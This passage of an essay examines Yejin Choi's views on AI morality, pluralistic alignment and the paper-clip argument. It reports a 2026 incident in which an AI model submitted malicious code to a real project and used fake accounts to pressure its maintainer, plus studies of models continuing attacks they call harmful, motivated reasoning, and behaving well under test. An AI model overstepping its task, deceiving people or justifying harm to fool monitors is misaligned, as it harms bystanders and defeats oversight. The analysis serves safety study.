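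Choi also wants AI to "avoid the obviously bad cases", and says that it shouldn't agree when somebody denies the Holocaust. A model can't identify those cases from any distribution of opinions. If a tenth of some population denied the Holocaust, a model that matched the population would give denial a probability of 0.1. The model has to judge Holocaust denial by the evidence, and racism by a moral standard that holds even where the majority is prejudiced.

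Both versions of the Delphi paper draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgments and later added that general principles of justice must correct them. The 2025 article describes an experimental hybrid that tries to do both. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgments of the whole, the parts and some paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme questions from the public demo, but 2.0% worse on ordinary Norm Bank items. It rated "Mass genocide for greater good" negative, whereas Delphi had rated it neutral. Someone still had to choose the ten rules, which are a moral framework that applies to everybody.

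Choi rejects a single framework but also needs one, if only a minimal one, to mark the limits of acceptable disagreement. When Marchese asked what it would look like to "solve" value pluralism, she said she had no clear-cut answers and didn't know "what 'solving' should look like".

### Three ways to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect a range of human values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen, Choi and colleagues, made the goal more precise by defining three versions of it. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable, puts all the reasonable answers into one reply. Asked about the closet door, it would explain why most people don't mind, when it matters and why some would always close it. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective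 the user requests, such as that of a very tidy person. A distributional model, asked about the door many times, would give the three answers in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1.

Only the distributional model does what Choi described with her language-model analogy. The Overton model fits her wish for AI that can recognize where people disagree. It is probably also more useful to someone who asks only once, because the distributional model would give them a single answer drawn at random. But the Overton model raises the problem of the obviously bad cases again, since somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

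The training that turns a language model into a chatbot can work against value pluralism. If most raters prefer the reply "it's fine", the model that scores replies will favor it, and the chatbot earns the highest score by giving it every time, the same result as with majority labels. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much its replies narrow. Morrison reports in *David, Goliath, and the future of AI* that Choi, who has since moved to Stanford, argues that standard methods of this kind often smooth away the diversity of a model's responses.

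Liwei Jiang, who had led the work on Delphi, studied the narrowing of AI output with Choi and others in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. In one example, 25 models from several companies each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The team also gathered 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each item, and found that automatic scoring models matched people less well where the raters disagreed. Developers use such scoring models in training, so this weakness could affect how AI handles moral views as well as metaphors.

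*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Sorensen, Choi and others, proposes a remedy similar to the closet-door calculation. They collected over 90 tasks, from more than 40 sources, that call for a spread of answers rather than a single one, and trained models on individual answers drawn from those spreads. On datasets left out of training, the models often matched the distribution of human answers better than both the original language models and their chatbot versions. However, a model trained this way can only match the population whose answers someone has collected.

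### How well models reproduce disagreement in 2026

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with people, using data from twenty surveys and experiments. In most tests, the researchers gave a model a description of a person and asked it to answer as that person would. They conclude that models "smooth away human variation". When they reworded questions about values without changing the meaning, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so 100% of the time.

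That result is less relevant to Choi's concern than it looks. Someone who changes an answer because of the wording is probably being inconsistent, and an AI can respect the diversity of human values without copying that inconsistency. The answers to a question about immigration are more relevant. People used all eleven points of the scale, but GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a range of different people, used only points 6 to 10, which left out the views at one end.

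On a set of personality questions, Chidichimo and colleagues also measured how much of a model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the share of people who gave each answer. The best model would need to move 38% on average. A model whose answer about the closet door was always "fine" would need to move 40%.

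## Which dangers Choi took seriously

Choi acknowledged to Marchese that an AI could impose one moral framework on everybody, make dangerous suggestions, especially to children, make racist and sexist statements, or agree with Holocaust denial. She also acknowledged the dangers of private interests tipping an AI's values and of people setting "stupid A.I." to optimize one thing. She discounted the popular ideas that AI is sentient and that AGI is imminent.

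### Sentience and AGI

Choi was harsher about people who believe in sentient AI than about the idea itself. She compared them to believers in tarot cards and conspiracy theories. She told Marchese that her own skepticism, which came from seeing AI's flaws up close, might change. But those flaws are evidence about what a system can do, and they don't settle whether it can feel. Few people doubt that a horse feels pain, even though it cannot say how many eyes it has. Likewise, the improvement in language models since 2022 doesn't show that they feel anything.

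Choi made a better argument that autumn, when she told Weinberger (2022), in *The Seattle MacArthur Fellow who teaches common sense to computers*, that people tend to "project meaning" onto output that seems creative. Language models learn from text by people who describe their feelings, so a model can write convincingly about feelings whether or not it has any. A model's statements about its own feelings are therefore very weak evidence, although this doesn't prove them false. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about what sentience requires and have no test that all sides accept.

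Choi's remark about AGI, "There's no reason to believe so", was a fair reply to people who inferred AGI from GPT-3's best answers, but it proved a poor guide to what followed. In 2026 GPT-5.2 beat people on everyday questions in text, and by November AI was contributing to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. That same year, GPT-5.5 still failed most of the visual puzzles that people found easy. Whether such gaps rule out AGI depends on the definition, but there are now serious reasons to think it is close.

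### Harmful output and private interests

Most of the dangers on Choi's list concern what an AI writes. She explained where the racism and sexism come from. Caregivers explain very simple things to children, and schools give them textbooks that adults have written and revised with care, but developers of AI "just feed it raw data", she said. A model trained to match that data learns the internet's bigotry too.

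Human labels only partly correct this. Choi described comments that she considers clear microaggressions but others defend as free speech, and the annotators who label training data may disagree in the same way. She wanted more regulation of how people develop and use AI, but thought it would not be enough, because researchers also had to learn about the ethical problems and work on them. She also agreed that people who release tools that lack common sense must bear some responsibility for them. The Times interview contains nothing about regulation, so anyone who reads only that would think Choi relied more on technical solutions than she did.

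Private interests are a harder problem for technical solutions. Marchese asked whether an AI might someday refuse its designers' unethical goals, for example by declining to exploit children's privacy for a social media company. Choi said that this was the aspiration, but that somebody's interest "inevitably" tips the scale. Her example, Delphi's left-leaning crowd workers, is much milder than Marchese's. The workers gained nothing from the bias, and a more varied group might reduce it. A company that profits from exploiting children's data has a reason to keep its AI the way it is, so better training methods won't help unless somebody can make the company use them.

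### The paper-clip example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paper-clip machine in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paper clips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paper-clip factories. It could do this without hating people, because they and everything they live on take up material and space it could use. Bostrom suggested that well-meaning programmers could cause this by making a mistake when designing the machine's goals.

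Asked whether the example was concerning, Choi said "No", but described when something like it would be. In her account, the harm comes from pursuing a single goal without the norms that people take for granted. A manager who asks staff for more paper clips, for instance, doesn't tell them not to melt down the cars in the parking lot. Adding the rule "Don't kill people" would not fix this, she said, because the machine "might then kill all the plants". It needs common sense, which rules out "extreme, degenerative solutions" without anyone listing them.

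The argument about the added rule is sound, and a small example shows why. Suppose the machine can choose among four plans:

| Plan | Paper clips |
|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 1 million |
| Melt down every car in the city | 1 billion |
| Replace all the world's plants with factories | 1 trillion |
| Do the same and kill everyone who objects | 2 trillion |

The machine picks the plan with the most paper clips, which is the last one. If the programmers forbid killing people, it picks the plan one row up, which destroys the plants. A rule removes plans from the list, but the machine still chooses the most productive plan left, which will usually be extreme. To get an ordinary factory, the programmers must think of every plan that would make more paper clips, which is as hopeless as listing every reason a bird might not fly.

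Safeguards can fail in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which brings about whichever future scores highest on the user's specifications. It has a button for users who regret their wish, and any future in which somebody presses it gets a terrible score. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, so that future avoids the terrible score.

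Choi's remedy is less clear, because she uses "common sense" for two things. One is knowledge of facts about the world. She says it is common sense not to kill all the plants "in order to preserve human lives", presumably because people would starve without them. A machine that already obeyed the rule about people could use this fact to work out that the rule protects plants too. The other is a preference for plans that avoid extreme solutions. The machine in the table could predict that the third plan would horrify people and still rank it above the first, because its score counts only paper clips.

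Choi also calls deploying such a machine "more of a human error than an A.I. error". Bostrom could agree, since his own version begins with a programming mistake. Blaming people doesn't make the outcome less likely or less severe, but it does suggest trying the machine on small jobs first. This precaution seems more promising to people who see AI as an ordinary technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. A company would probably notice that an ordinary machine took instructions dangerously literally before giving it control of a factory. But Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a clever enough machine would behave well during the trial so that it would be given the factory.

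### Knowing and caring

Choi worries about "stupid A.I.", whereas Bostrom imagines a brilliant machine. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He treats intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, which doesn't determine the end. He also argued that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. A paper-clip machine that understood human norms could use that understanding to predict who would try to stop it. Choi wanted norms and values to serve as "background knowledge for A.I.", but on Bostrom's view this knowledge could make a machine with the wrong goal more dangerous.

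Rob Bensinger gave this objection its best-known form in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that an advanced AI may eventually work out what its programmers wanted, but will not change its goals to match unless they have already built it to do so. The title is slightly misleading, because the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given.

This argument fits a machine whose goal is a handwritten formula, separate from what the machine knows. Developers build chatbots differently. A chatbot learns human norms from text, and further training on people's ratings rewards it for acting on many of them. Matthew Barnett therefore argued in 2023 that people should revise their views if, around 2015, they had expected it to be hard to make an AI follow human values. Defenders of the older argument replied that they had never doubted an advanced AI would understand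 human values, and that the hard part had always been making it care about them. Barnett said he understood this distinction, but his point was that chatbots carry out their users' intended instructions as well as understand them.

I think Barnett is right to treat behavior as better evidence than understanding. But ordinary conversations mostly test cases where being helpful and respecting human norms require the same thing. A harder test is a long, difficult task that the AI can finish most easily by violating a norm it can state.

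### What one model did and what it said

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such a case in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

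Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

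This is strong evidence that a model can state a norm and fail to act on it, so the background knowledge Choi discussed is not enough alone. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts about who would get hurt. This supports the simple added rules that Choi thought naive, although a model that ignores a direct prohibition 12% of the time is hardly safe.

The experiment doesn't establish that Mythos 5 understood the harm and was indifferent to it. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the other runs, the model may never have applied knowledge it could state when asked, much as people can list flightless birds but overlook a bird in a stew. Mythos 5 also often concluded, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated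 reasoning". They suspect that training favored conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since a plainer one about whether the maintainer was real produced a clear gap in only three models. The exception, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also seemed more aware that it might be in an alignment test. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would ignore a norm in other work.

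The incident only partly fits Choi's description of "stupid A.I." that people set to optimize one thing. Mythos 5 had one task and pursued it too far, but it was by no means stupid. Humans also erred by giving it a way to reach real people, and UK AISI now stresses that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### The Security Council briefing

Choi later led research at the chipmaker Nvidia and became a professor at Stanford. On September 24, 2025, she briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. Her main concern, as she put it in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025), was that "a mere handful of companies in just a few countries" build the most advanced models. She blamed this on the industry's reliance on ever more data and computing power, which most of the world cannot afford. In her view, science loses ideas as a result, and most people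 have no say in what AI becomes.

She also told the council that leading models work less well in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. She argued that developers could not fix this by patching gaps afterward and would have to rethink the training data, the learning objectives and the tests. She asked governments to fund risky research, shared datasets and computing power, and training for researchers in countries that currently lack it. Her concern in 2022 about one moral framework for everybody had shifted to who can afford to build alternatives.

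Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, gave a more alarming briefing at the same meeting. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still didn't know how to design AI that would not harm people. He warned of loss of human control, malicious uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of economic, political or military power. Choi did not discuss loss of control or malicious use in her text.

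Bengio and Choi both objected to a few people controlling advanced AI. Bengio feared what those people might do with so much power, while Choi regretted losing what everyone else could contribute. Their remedies may also conflict. Choi wanted many more people to be able to build advanced AI, which could put dangerous abilities in more hands, while Bengio wanted governments to have substantial control over it. Cheap models that do one harmless job well would reduce this conflict.

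### Noeri

Choi and the Stanford computer scientist Carlos Guestrin launched a company, Noeri, on November 16, 2026. In its vision statement, *The plural of intelligence*, they call for many kinds of AI, "built and owned by those who know their problems best". They warn that the alternative is "a single superintelligence, owned by a few", whose blind spots would become everyone's. Choi was now treating superintelligence, which goes well beyond the AGI she had dismissed in 2022, as a serious possibility. But the warning comes with no date or probability, so it doesn't show that she had come to expect superintelligence soon.

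The warning also helps Noeri sell its alternative, which is specialized AI that a company builds from its own data and keeps. Dina (2026) reports in *Stanford professors’ AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia* that Noeri raised $110 million from investors including Nvidia, Choi's former employer. Choi had made much the same case to the Security Council more than a year earlier, before the company existed, so she evidently didn't invent the argument to sell the product. But Noeri's customers are companies and scientists, and it is unclear what they will do for the languages and countries she said AI had left out.

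Dividing AI among many owners doesn't solve the problem of private interests either. If somebody's interest always tips an AI's values, as Choi told Marchese, then a thousand companies with their own AI will each tip its values toward their own interests. That may be better than one company doing so for everybody, but a customer of any one of them is no better protected.

Noeri also describes its product as self-improving AI, in a narrower sense than a machine that redesigns itself until nobody can control it. According to Dina, the system studies how a business works and then changes the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and sometimes the models themselves. It explains each change, and a person must approve it, much as programmers review one another's code.

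This safeguard is sensible, and it keeps responsibility with people, as Choi did in 2022. But it is only as good as the reviewer's judgment of the change, and a busy reviewer will rely on the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models sometimes justify harmful actions with bad reasoning that makes the actions look harmless, and warned that this could make them harder for monitors to catch. They did not test Noeri's systems.
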